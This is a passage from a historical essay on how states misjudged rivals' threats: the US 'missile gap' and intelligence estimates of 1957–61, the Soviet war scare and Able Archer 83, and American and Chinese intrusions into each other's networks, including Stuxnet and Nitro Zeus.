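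The alarm began in August 1957, when the Soviet news agency announced a successful ICBM test. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, describe the launch as a psychological shock to the American public. Sputnik was harmless, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a bomb to Chicago, and nobody had a defence against such a missile.

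### The Gaither report

On 7 November 1957, a panel of scientists, businessmen and former officials presented a secret report to President Eisenhower's National Security Council. The council had commissioned it in April as one of several studies of fallout shelters and civil defence, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The report was named after the panel's first director, H. Rowan Gaither, and covered much more than shelters. A congressional committee later printed it as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (Joint Committee on Defense Production, 1976).

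The panel was most afraid of a surprise attack on the Strategic Air Command, whose bombers were the main American means of retaliation. It thought the Soviet Union might have enough missiles to attack the bomber bases by 1959, but the United States would not have reliable warning of a missile attack, or bombers ready to take off within minutes, until 1961 or 1962. In between, the bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable". The panel wanted to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its measures to strengthen deterrence would cost $19 billion over five years, and protecting civilians would cost another $25 billion. The whole defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

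The report also contained reasons for Soviet leaders to be afraid, though the panel did not present them that way. The panel judged that the United States could already make a decisive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that Soviet bombers could not retaliate adequately if they were caught on their bases in a quiet period. Even so, it concluded that the Soviet Union was arming more than defence could explain. It admitted having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. Eisenhower did not adopt the panel's programme, and defence spending rose only slightly.

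### Khrushchev's boasts

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief in Soviet strength. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms for Germany and Berlin. In February 1959, before that deadline expired, he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the agency. The analysts had little evidence to check it against. Only three months earlier, CIA analysts (1958) had re-examined the evidence and described the Soviet ICBM threat up to then as "largely psychological in nature".

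### What the estimates predicted

The American government's main forecasts were national intelligence estimates, which the CIA drew up jointly with the intelligence branches of the armed services and the State Department. Agencies that disagreed could say so in footnotes.

The early estimates gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could have if it tried, not the number it was likely to have. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) estimated that the Soviet Union could have its first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and 500 missiles two or three years later. The next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (published by the State Department), gave later dates. Its footnotes warned that the figures of 100 and 500 missiles were arbitrary, chosen to measure Soviet capacity. *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities*,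 a 1959 CIA memorandum, explained that the dates kept slipping because the Soviet Union had tested fewer missiles than expected and because building launch sites and training crews would take longer than analysts had assumed.

| Date of estimate | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 at the earliest | | 500 at the latest | |
| August 1958 | 100 | 500 at the earliest | 500 at the latest | |
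| February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 (CIA director's view) | | 150 | | 400 |
| June 1961 | | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | | 10–25 | | 75–125 |
| Launchers later found to have existed | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The first two rows count missiles that the Soviet Union could have. The other rows count launchers that analysts expected it to have. The launcher figures are for mid-year, except the September 1961 figure of 10–25, which is for that month.

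The change in method came from a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. In November 1958 the panel expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July. By the time it met again in August 1959 there had been only 15, and it concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The February 1960 estimate, titled *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* in the State Department's edition, therefore forecast what the Soviet Union would probably build.

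This looked suspicious in an election year. Parkinson and Potter report that one defence secretary told the Senate in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, and that his successor said in January 1960 that there was no gap. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat who wanted to be president, had the CIA director, Allen Dulles, questioned for most of a day about why the measure had changed.

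The new yardstick was sounder than the old one, but the forecast based on it for 1961 was still at least 35 times too high. Analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing, the SS-6, in large numbers. The SS-6 was a good rocket, but it was hard to use as a weapon because it weighed about 500,000 pounds, had to be moved by rail, and used a super-cold fuel that crews could not keep in its tanks for long. The Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to deploy very few and wait for a smaller missile. Like the British Admiralty in 1909, the Americans mistook good evidence of what their rival could build for evidence of what it was building.

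### How the agencies read the same evidence

By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might be basing ICBMs and had confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, had asked American contractors what it took to deploy ICBMs. He estimated that deploying 500 on the forecast schedule would require up to half a million construction workers and many factories, but nobody had seen signs of work on that scale.

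The Army and Navy concluded that the launchers did not exist. They argued in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) that building sites for such a cumbersome missile was a major undertaking, and that American intelligence would have detected any substantial programme. The Air Force attributed the lack of evidence to Soviet secrecy and poor coverage. It thought it had reasonably good evidence of deployment in six areas, and was examining about 20 more. It added that if some of these turned out to be mistakes, others would "undoubtedly" replace them. The table gives the number of launchers each agency expected in June 1961.

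| Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| Later found | 4 | 38 | 91 |

Much of the disagreement depended on how much of the Soviet territory suitable for ICBMs American intelligence agencies could observe. Suppose they could observe a fifth of it, and that the Soviet Union had either one launch complex or twelve, scattered at random. (The main estimate and the Air Force both assumed between 10 and 15.) A search would miss a single complex 80% of the time but all twelve only 7% of the time, so finding nothing would be more than eleven times as likely if there were one complex as if there were twelve. If the agencies could observe only a twentieth of the territory, finding nothing would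 be less than twice as likely. The Air Force was right that a poor search proves little, but it gave no good reason to prefer the highest number that the search had failed to rule out.

The Air Force based its estimates of Soviet missile numbers largely on its beliefs about Soviet aims. It regarded the Soviet Union as a greedy state seeking world domination, and reasoned that such a state would want "decisive military superiority" and build whatever that required. Most of the other agencies thought Soviet leaders wanted a force large enough to deter an attack, or to strike first if they believed one was coming. These agencies expected cost and uncertainty to keep the Soviet Union from seeking more.

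The State Department's intelligence director, Roger Hilsman, objected for a different reason. He thought the most likely figure was about 100 launchers, but he wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviet Union could have, which he put at 200. He argued that policymakers needed the higher number because it was the one that bore on national security. This is a sensible way to plan for a single danger, but if both sides arm against the largest force the other could have, each will build more than the other's actual forces justify.

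Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate suited the services' short-term interests. The Air Force owned the bombers and the land-based ICBMs, and a large Soviet force was an argument for more of both. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a low estimate suited them. These interests better explain why the services disagreed than which of them was right. Although the State Department had no missiles to buy, its figures were also above the CIA's.

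### Corona and the end of the gap

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane that was due to fly over suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Eisenhower then ended flights over the Soviet Union, which for a while made it harder to determine the size of the Soviet missile force. The August estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, also published by the State Department, gave three possible Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, because the agencies could not agree on one.

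That month, a satellite in the secret Corona programme returned 20 pounds of film from orbit, containing the first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In December another satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time. In June and July 1961, photographs showed two launch complexes.

Other evidence agreed with the photographs. In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad and killed the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. Moscow radio blamed his death on an air crash. Analysts slowly worked out what had happened and realised that a replacement for the SS-6 was coming. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. The June 1961 estimate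 mentioned similar reports in a footnote but still gave a figure of 50 to 100 launchers.

On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate, which the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They lowered their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers and expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again, putting the current force at about 50. The estimate also confirmed that the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which were mostly aimed at Europe and could not reach the United States.

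### Why the Americans kept building

By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles. In the first weeks after Sputnik, the Gaither panel had asked for 600 ICBMs and about 18 submarines.

Fear explains the start of this build-up fairly well. Until 1961 nobody could rule out a large Soviet force, and American planners knew that their bombers were vulnerable. But Eisenhower read the same estimates as his critics and resisted most of their demands, so the evidence did not require a build-up on this scale. He could not easily answer his critics in public because the best evidence came from secret flights.

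John F. Kennedy made the gap a major issue in his 1960 campaign. A veteran of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, later recalled that newspapers at the time credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of launchers. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The next month Kennedy asked Congress to raise the planned number of missile submarines from 19 to 29 and to double production capacity for Minuteman, the new American ICBM.

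Fear of an existing Soviet lead is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because McNamara and Kennedy settled on about a thousand Minuteman missiles after the September 1961 estimate, when they knew that the United States was far ahead. In a 1967 speech, McNamara defended the decision by saying that the Soviet Union had been able to build a large force and that, although he had no evidence that it planned to, a careful planner had to allow for the possibility. He added that with better information, the United States would not have needed so many missiles.

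McNamara may well have believed this, but he also had reason to prefer blaming caution rather than politics for building too many missiles. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked in Kennedy's White House, remembered that some of the staff doubted the need for so many. He suspected that McNamara, who was already fighting the Air Force over a new bomber, felt unable to cut its missile plans further. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, had been pressing for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to the military writer John Gresham.

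Fear of a future Soviet build-up probably made a large American programme acceptable, and bargaining with the Air Force and Congress then strongly influenced its size. Kennedy could win votes with the missile gap only because voters were already frightened. But once he had promised to close the gap, the programme continued even after he learned that there had never been one.

### The Gilpatric speech

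In the autumn of 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev had renewed his demands in June, and East Germany had begun to build the Berlin Wall in August. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told business leaders in Virginia that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union had used. He made clear that the government no longer took Soviet boasts at face value. Some of this was already public, because the columnist Joseph Alsop had leaked the main finding of the September estimate in *The Washington Post* four weeks earlier.

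Gilpatric wanted to reassure America's allies and discourage Khrushchev from taking risks over Berlin, as the deterrence model recommends. But the speech also gave Soviet leaders a new reason to be afraid. Their few launch sites could not withstand a nuclear attack and depended on concealment. If the Americans could count the sites, they could also target them. In June, CIA analysts had predicted that Soviet planners would expect American satellites to make concealment less effective. The photographs that reassured the Americans therefore also made a Soviet force that relied on concealment more vulnerable to a first strike.

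### Did it lead to the missiles in Cuba?

In May 1962, seven months after the speech, the Soviet leadership decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many historians have connected the two events. Khrushchev needed more missiles that could reach the United States, but his new ICBM was not yet available in large numbers. He had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could hit American cities from Cuba. The Soviets planned to install 40 launchers there. They had 38 ICBM launchers at home in mid-1962, so the Cuban force would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles they could fire at the United States at once.

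Khrushchev gave a different main reason in his memoirs, saying that he wanted to prevent another attack on Cuba. The United States had sponsored an invasion by exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro. The deployment partly supports his account, because it included more than 40,000 Soviet troops, coastal defences and short-range nuclear weapons. But Soviet troops alone might have deterred an invasion, much as the small Western garrison did in West Berlin. Protecting Cuba did not require missiles that could reach Washington. Khrushchev also wrote that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power.

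Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey and thought the Americans should learn how it felt to have enemy missiles next door. But there were only 15, and they added little to the threat the Soviet Union already faced from bombers and submarines. They seem to have been more a precedent and justification for him than a reason to run such a risk. Berlin is a more plausible motive, since two ultimatums had failed there and he planned to press his demands again after the American elections in November. The political scientist Graham Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow find Berlin and the missile balance the most convincing explanations. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, give more weight to Khrushchev's worry about losing Cuba.

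The missile balance explains the choice of weapons better than any other motive, and the danger to Cuba explains the location and many of the troops. It is much harder to show that Gilpatric's speech was decisive. Khrushchev already knew how few ICBMs he had, and the United States would have had a large lead without the speech. The speech did make it impossible for him to keep using false claims of missile strength as a substitute for real missiles. It probably made the Cuban plan more attractive, but it is unlikely to have been enough by itself.

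### What the bluff cost

The crisis of October 1962 ended when Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey. The two governments set up a hotline the following year.

Khrushchev's boasts won him attention but no settlement in Berlin, and they helped American advocates of a large missile force get it built. Unlike the states in Richardson's equations, the United States reacted to arms that its rival only claimed to have, and it was rich enough to build real ones in response. The Soviet Union then had to respond to more than a thousand American ICBMs with an economy that the Gaither panel estimated was a little over a third the size of the American one in 1957.

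Secrecy had protected the Soviet Union while it was weak, but it also meant that Khrushchev could not have corrected the American forecasts even if he had wanted to. To prove that he had only four launchers, he would have had to show them to the Americans, who would then have known exactly what to destroy. He could have stopped boasting without taking that risk.

After the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force during the rest of the decade, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

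## The Soviet war scare of the early 1980s

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, but its leaders had reason to fear that a surprise American attack could destroy most of them. From 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, searched for signs that such an attack was coming. In November 1983 Soviet air units in Central Europe went on alert during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that simulated the start of a nuclear war. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought a real attack was near.

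The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the White House, studied the scare at length in a secret report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. But it interviewed no Soviet officials and had few Soviet papers beyond those a defector had supplied, as The World (2015) noted in *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*.

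### What Soviet leaders were afraid of

The top Soviet commanders of the 1980s had come of age during the Second World War and remembered Germany's surprise invasion of 1941. The historian Simon Miles traces much of their preoccupation with surprise to that experience in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Soviet military writers also held that the side that launched the first massed nuclear strike would gain an overwhelming advantage. In Soviet exercises, NATO's surprise attacks always developed from a large training manoeuvre. The Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover when it sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968, so its officers knew the tactic could work.

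Soviet forces were also vulnerable to a surprise attack, despite their size. Nearly all the missiles in silos could launch within minutes, but no bombers stood ready to take off at short notice, and only 15 to 18% of the missile submarines were normally at sea. The Advisory Board estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war aims required. In 1957 the Gaither panel had similarly feared that Soviet missiles might destroy American bombers before they could take off.

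By 1983, new radars and satellites had increased the Soviet Union's warning of an American ICBM attack to about 30 minutes. But NATO was preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Soviets calculated that these would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. Probably no more than three Soviet leaders could authorise a nuclear launch, and one of them, General Secretary Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill. The Pershing II's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500. NATO regarded the missile as a response to the SS-20, a Soviet missile aimed at Western Europe, while Soviet analysts seem to have seen it as a step towards a first strike.

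American ships and aircraft were also probing Soviet defences, but it is hard to tell how much this added to the fear. The Board learned that American commanders had great freedom in how they exercised their forces and that some used it aggressively. It did not try to match their operations with Soviet reactions, though it thought a new Soviet naval infantry brigade in the far north was probably a response to the US Navy's strategy of operating closer to Soviet territory.

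In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles. Andropov replied in the newspaper *Pravda* that it might appeal to a layman because it seemed defensive, but that the United States was still building offensive forces for a first strike. Miles explains that Warsaw Pact leaders imagined new, accurate American missiles destroying most Soviet weapons and the defences stopping any that survived. Reagan thought the system might take twenty years or more to develop.

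### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American government was preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB made warning of a nuclear attack its top priority. The operation became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, with an extra letter for "surprise".

In February 1983 the KGB sent its London station a standing order to look for signs that NATO was preparing to attack. Moscow expected seven to ten days to pass between a preliminary decision to attack and the attack, so its officers hoped to detect the preparations in that time. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new.

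The KGB looked for signs that a government might be preparing for war, including full car parks at government offices, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to evacuate their collections. It also watched the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. Most of these things also happen in peacetime. The final list, which the Warsaw Pact intelligence services completed only in 1986, had 292 indicators. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in any peaceful fortnight, about 15 would appear each fortnight on average.

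A single sign should therefore have raised the estimated chance of an attack very little. Suppose the chance that NATO is preparing an attack is one in 10,000, and that a blood drive is ten times as likely before an attack as in peacetime. News of a blood drive then raises the chance to only about one in 1,000. An analyst in Moscow who received many such reports, without being told how common these events were in peacetime, could easily have drawn a much more alarming conclusion.

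According to the Advisory Board, the London officers who worked on RYAN did not believe an attack was imminent. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But Moscow kept demanding evidence, so they sent what they could find, often without context or sources. In March 1984 they sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". Moscow praised their report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. The Board described a cycle in which worried leaders demanded reports that worried them further.

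However, these examples date from after Able Archer. Much of the evidence about the London station also comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain. He later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously. This helps explain the cycle, because officers who doubted the theory could still produce alarming reports by following orders.

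### The computer model

The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. The KGB had told the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance without one. The model began operating in 1979. About 200 KGB employees entered new data with help from economists and military experts, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

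The Board reported that the model contained 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not see the list, but understood that the elements came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The program combined them into a rating of Soviet power on a scale where American power was 100, and the Politburo reportedly received the results every month.

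| Soviet rating | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The rating the model gave by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

A model like this can show whether a country is falling behind, and building one can make experts state which factors they think matter. The downward trend in the Soviet rating was plausible, since the Soviet economy was in trouble and the United States was rearming. But because the rating is a ratio, it can fall even if Soviet strength does not. If Soviet strength stayed the same and American strength grew by a third, the rating would drop from 60 to 45. A further American increase of one-eighth would lower it to 40.

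The model measured how close the United States was to decisive superiority, but not whether it wanted to attack. KGB analysts assumed that a decisively superior United States might attack, so a lower Soviet rating looked like a greater danger of war, although the model did not test that assumption. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of ICBMs and a much smaller economy than the United States, yet the Americans did not attack, which is some evidence against the assumption.

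A single overall rating also could not show whether the Soviet Union could deter an attack. A country rated 40 with enough missiles that would survive a first strike could be safer than a country rated 70 without them. Experts set the thresholds by judgement, but the precise numbers may have made them look like measurements. The Board suspected that this apparent precision appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

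The Board wrote that the program was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Such an attack would have been closer to preventive than pre-emptive, because a low rating does not show that the enemy is about to strike. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and said it was unclear how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

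Miles doubts that RYAN had much influence in 1983. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The work was going on in a research institute. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". As late as 1986, Warsaw Pact officials thought the technology needed significant improvement.

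This is hard to reconcile with the Board's account of a working model used to produce monthly reports for the Politburo. Perhaps the model of the overall balance was already running while the system for analysing signs of attack was still unfinished. Even so, a slow-moving index would have been little help in November 1983, when the urgent question was whether a particular NATO exercise was cover for an attack.

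### Able Archer 83

US-Soviet relations were already very bad when the exercise began. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Kryuchkov said privately that Soviet authorities had been convinced it was a spy plane. In October the United States invaded Grenada, and the first Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany by the end of the year.

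Able Archer ran from 7 to 11 November and was the last part of a larger series of exercises. In its script, wars in the Middle East drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO answered with a limited nuclear strike. When that failed to stop the advance, NATO asked permission for further strikes, received it on the afternoon of 10 November, and simulated the strikes the next morning, according to Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013).

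NATO held the Able Archer exercise every year, but in 1983 it used new procedures and message formats for releasing nuclear weapons. It also simulated moving its forces up through the stages of alert, whereas earlier exercises had started at the highest stage. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board heard that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

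The Soviet response was unusually large. Soviet aircraft made more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. From 4 to 10 November the air force suspended all other flights, probably, the Board thought, to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them, and some forces stood at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. But American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation of the Warsaw Pact.

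American commanders did not raise their own alert in response. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, told his superior that there was not enough evidence to do so. Officials in Washington learned the extent of the Soviet alert only two weeks after the exercise. The Board thought Perroots's advice fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear a surprise attack. If the Americans had raised their alert, Soviet observers looking for signs of real preparations would have found some.

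### How close was it to war?

In 1984 two American intelligence estimates concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the first, later said that the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans". The Board disagreed, and thought that key leaders had genuinely believed American superiority might lead to a sudden attack, and that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a strike during the exercise. It admitted that the depth of the concern was hard to gauge.

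Nate Jones reached a more alarming conclusion in a book of declassified documents he edited for the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington. He concluded that the exercise was realistic enough to risk an actual nuclear war. Jones and the Board cite secret orders as well as public speeches. William Casey, the director of the CIA, argued in June 1984 that the preparations had real drawbacks for the Soviet Union, including lost consumer goods and resentful troops. These drawbacks make it less likely that the whole scare was propaganda, although some of the measures he listed came months after Able Archer.

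Miles argues that no leader considered a pre-emptive strike or believed that Able Archer was cover for an attack. An East German briefing written before the exercise described the script accurately and said it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real launch order. The Politburo did not discuss the exercise at its first two meetings afterwards. Several senior officials, including Mikhail Gorbachev, later said it had never come to their attention.

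Miles also points out that on 26 September a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. They would have been unlikely to respond this way if they had expected an attack at any moment.

Some of Miles's other evidence is weaker. He says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, and that frightened commanders would not have relaxed then. This argument depends on the alert having ended that day, but the Board says only that it was over by 11 November and dates the suspension of flights to 10 November. Retired officers may also have been reluctant to admit that they had misread an exercise. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general, said in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, but the Board cites a 1984 report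 that he had called it imminent.

American recollections conflict too. Miles writes that the National Security Council kept Reagan and other leaders out of Able Archer to reassure Moscow, citing an interview with Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. But McFarlane told the Board that he could not remember hearing anything about the exercise.

Andropov's statements suggest that he feared a gradual American advantage more than an imminent attack. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". In June 1983 he warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, four times about nuclear war through miscalculation, according to notes released by the National Security Archive. The military precautions were real, and there is strong evidence of a general fear of American superiority, but the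 evidence that Soviet leaders were close to ordering a strike in November 1983 is poor.

The Board's main complaint was that American analysts had chosen the most likely explanation without asking what would happen if it was wrong. Even if there was only a 20% chance that the fear was real, caution would be the better policy if ignoring real fear would do ten times as much harm as making allowances for feigned fear. The expected harm from ignoring the fear (0.2 × 10) would be greater than the expected harm from caution (0.8 × 1). Caution could still do harm, because Soviet propaganda was trying to stop the missile deployments and American concessions might have rewarded it.

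### Documents released since 2015

The government declassified most of the Board's report in October 2015. In February 2021 the State Department published the 1989 memorandum by Perroots that had prompted the Board's study. Perroots wrote that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He also doubted the assurance that American intelligence would have detected a real alert.

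Miles (2021) replied in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that the memorandum did not prove that crews had loaded live nuclear weapons onto aircraft. He added that Perroots saw nothing especially alarming at the time and changed his mind after learning of Gordievsky's reports. But in a response released with the memorandum, the CIA called the alert abnormally high and the episode "worrisome". It also accepted that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended an American alert, with serious consequences.

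In 2025 the State Department removed these papers from the online version of its official history, after the CIA won a court case over a related request. The National Security Archive (2025) republished them with other documents, including a February 1984 article from a Soviet General Staff journal and a CIA study. The article complained that NATO's 1983 exercises were hard to tell from preparations for a real attack. The CIA study concluded that the Pershing II gave the Soviet Union an additional reason to strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. The study did not establish how much of the war scare was real fear and how much Soviet officials had created or used for their own ends.

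The new papers strengthen the case that Soviet officers worried that an exercise could be used as cover for an attack, and that the air alert was serious. They do not show that the Politburo expected an attack. The East German files on RYAN, which the Wilson Center published in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, contain little about Able Archer.

### What Reagan learned and changed

On 18 November 1983, a week after the Able Archer exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to do so. He planned to have a small group of experts help set up channels to Moscow. He did not mention the exercise, and he had other things on his mind, including *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that had greatly depressed him the previous month. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA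 (Fischer, 1997), reports that Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, also tried to use the war scare to influence his thinking.

McFarlane remembered Reagan as more sceptical. He said in 1988 that the president had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that neither should influence the United States. The diary is better evidence of what Reagan thought in 1983, but Reagan had not fully made up his mind. In March 1984 he was still asking his ambassador to Moscow whether the Soviets were truly afraid or just "huffing and puffing". When he read Casey's list of Soviet preparations that June, he called them "really scary".

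Reagan wanted to reassure Soviet leaders without giving up the military strength that frightened them, so he changed his tone and diplomacy more than his military programme. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory televised speech that stressed the two countries' common interest in peace. He also sent a personal emissary to Moscow, whom the Kremlin would not receive. But the Pershing II missiles had arrived on schedule, and Reagan kept the Strategic Defense Initiative.

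The Soviet Union had walked out of arms talks over the missiles but agreed in November 1984 to return. By then the feared attack had not come, the Soviet economy could not support an arms race with the United States, and younger leaders wanted better relations. Reagan met Gorbachev, the new general secretary, in November 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty that abolished both the Pershing II and the SS-20.

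## American and Chinese intrusions into each other's networks

A government that finds foreign hackers in its networks may be unable to tell whether they are spying or preparing an attack, because spies and saboteurs break in by the same methods and may then do very little for months. Soviet officers faced a similar problem in 1983, when they worried that a NATO exercise might be cover for an attack. The United States and China each accuse the other of prepositioning, or gaining hidden access to a rival's networks in peacetime to be able to disrupt them later. The public evidence against China is much more detailed than the evidence against the United States. But American officials have said openly since 2018 that they intend to operate inside foreign networks, so Chinese leaders also have some reason to be afraid.

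### Buchanan's argument

Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argued that two states that do not trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems, even if neither wants to harm the other. One reason is that cyberattacks take time to prepare. A country can build a missile at home and choose the target later, but code meant to damage a particular power station has to fit the equipment there. The attackers usually need to get into the station's network, study it and sometimes test the code on a replica. Buchanan adds that they cannot easily reuse the code against a different target. A government that waits for a crisis before starting this work will have no attack ready, even if it wanted one only as a deterrent.

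Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, required detailed knowledge of the plant in advance. Researchers and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so the program had to travel on infected portable drives or laptops. It exploited four zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. It did damage only where it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers, and there it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges in 2009 and 2010.

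The United States also prepared a much larger operation against Iran, known as Nitro Zeus. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017) describes how, early in the Obama administration, American hackers searched Iran's infrastructure for zero-day vulnerabilities. They entered the financial, transport and air defence systems, as well as the nuclear facility at Fordo, in case talks over Iran's nuclear programme failed. The talks produced an agreement in 2015, and the United States did not carry out the plan. If Iran had found the intruders, it could hardly have known that they were there only in case diplomacy failed.

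Iran found Stuxnet and built up its own hacking forces. In 2012 hackers linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and others flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. In a 2013 memorandum that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA observed that Iran had shown a clear ability to learn from what others did to it.

Buchanan also argues that a government can defend its own networks better if it has already broken into its rivals'. Other documents from Snowden show that the NSA got into the computers that Chinese hackers used for their operations. It learned who the hackers were, what tools they used, whom they had stolen from and whom they planned to steal from next. Corona satellites could photograph Soviet launch sites from orbit, but as Kello points out, a state can assess a rival's cyber capabilities only from deep inside the rival's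 computers.

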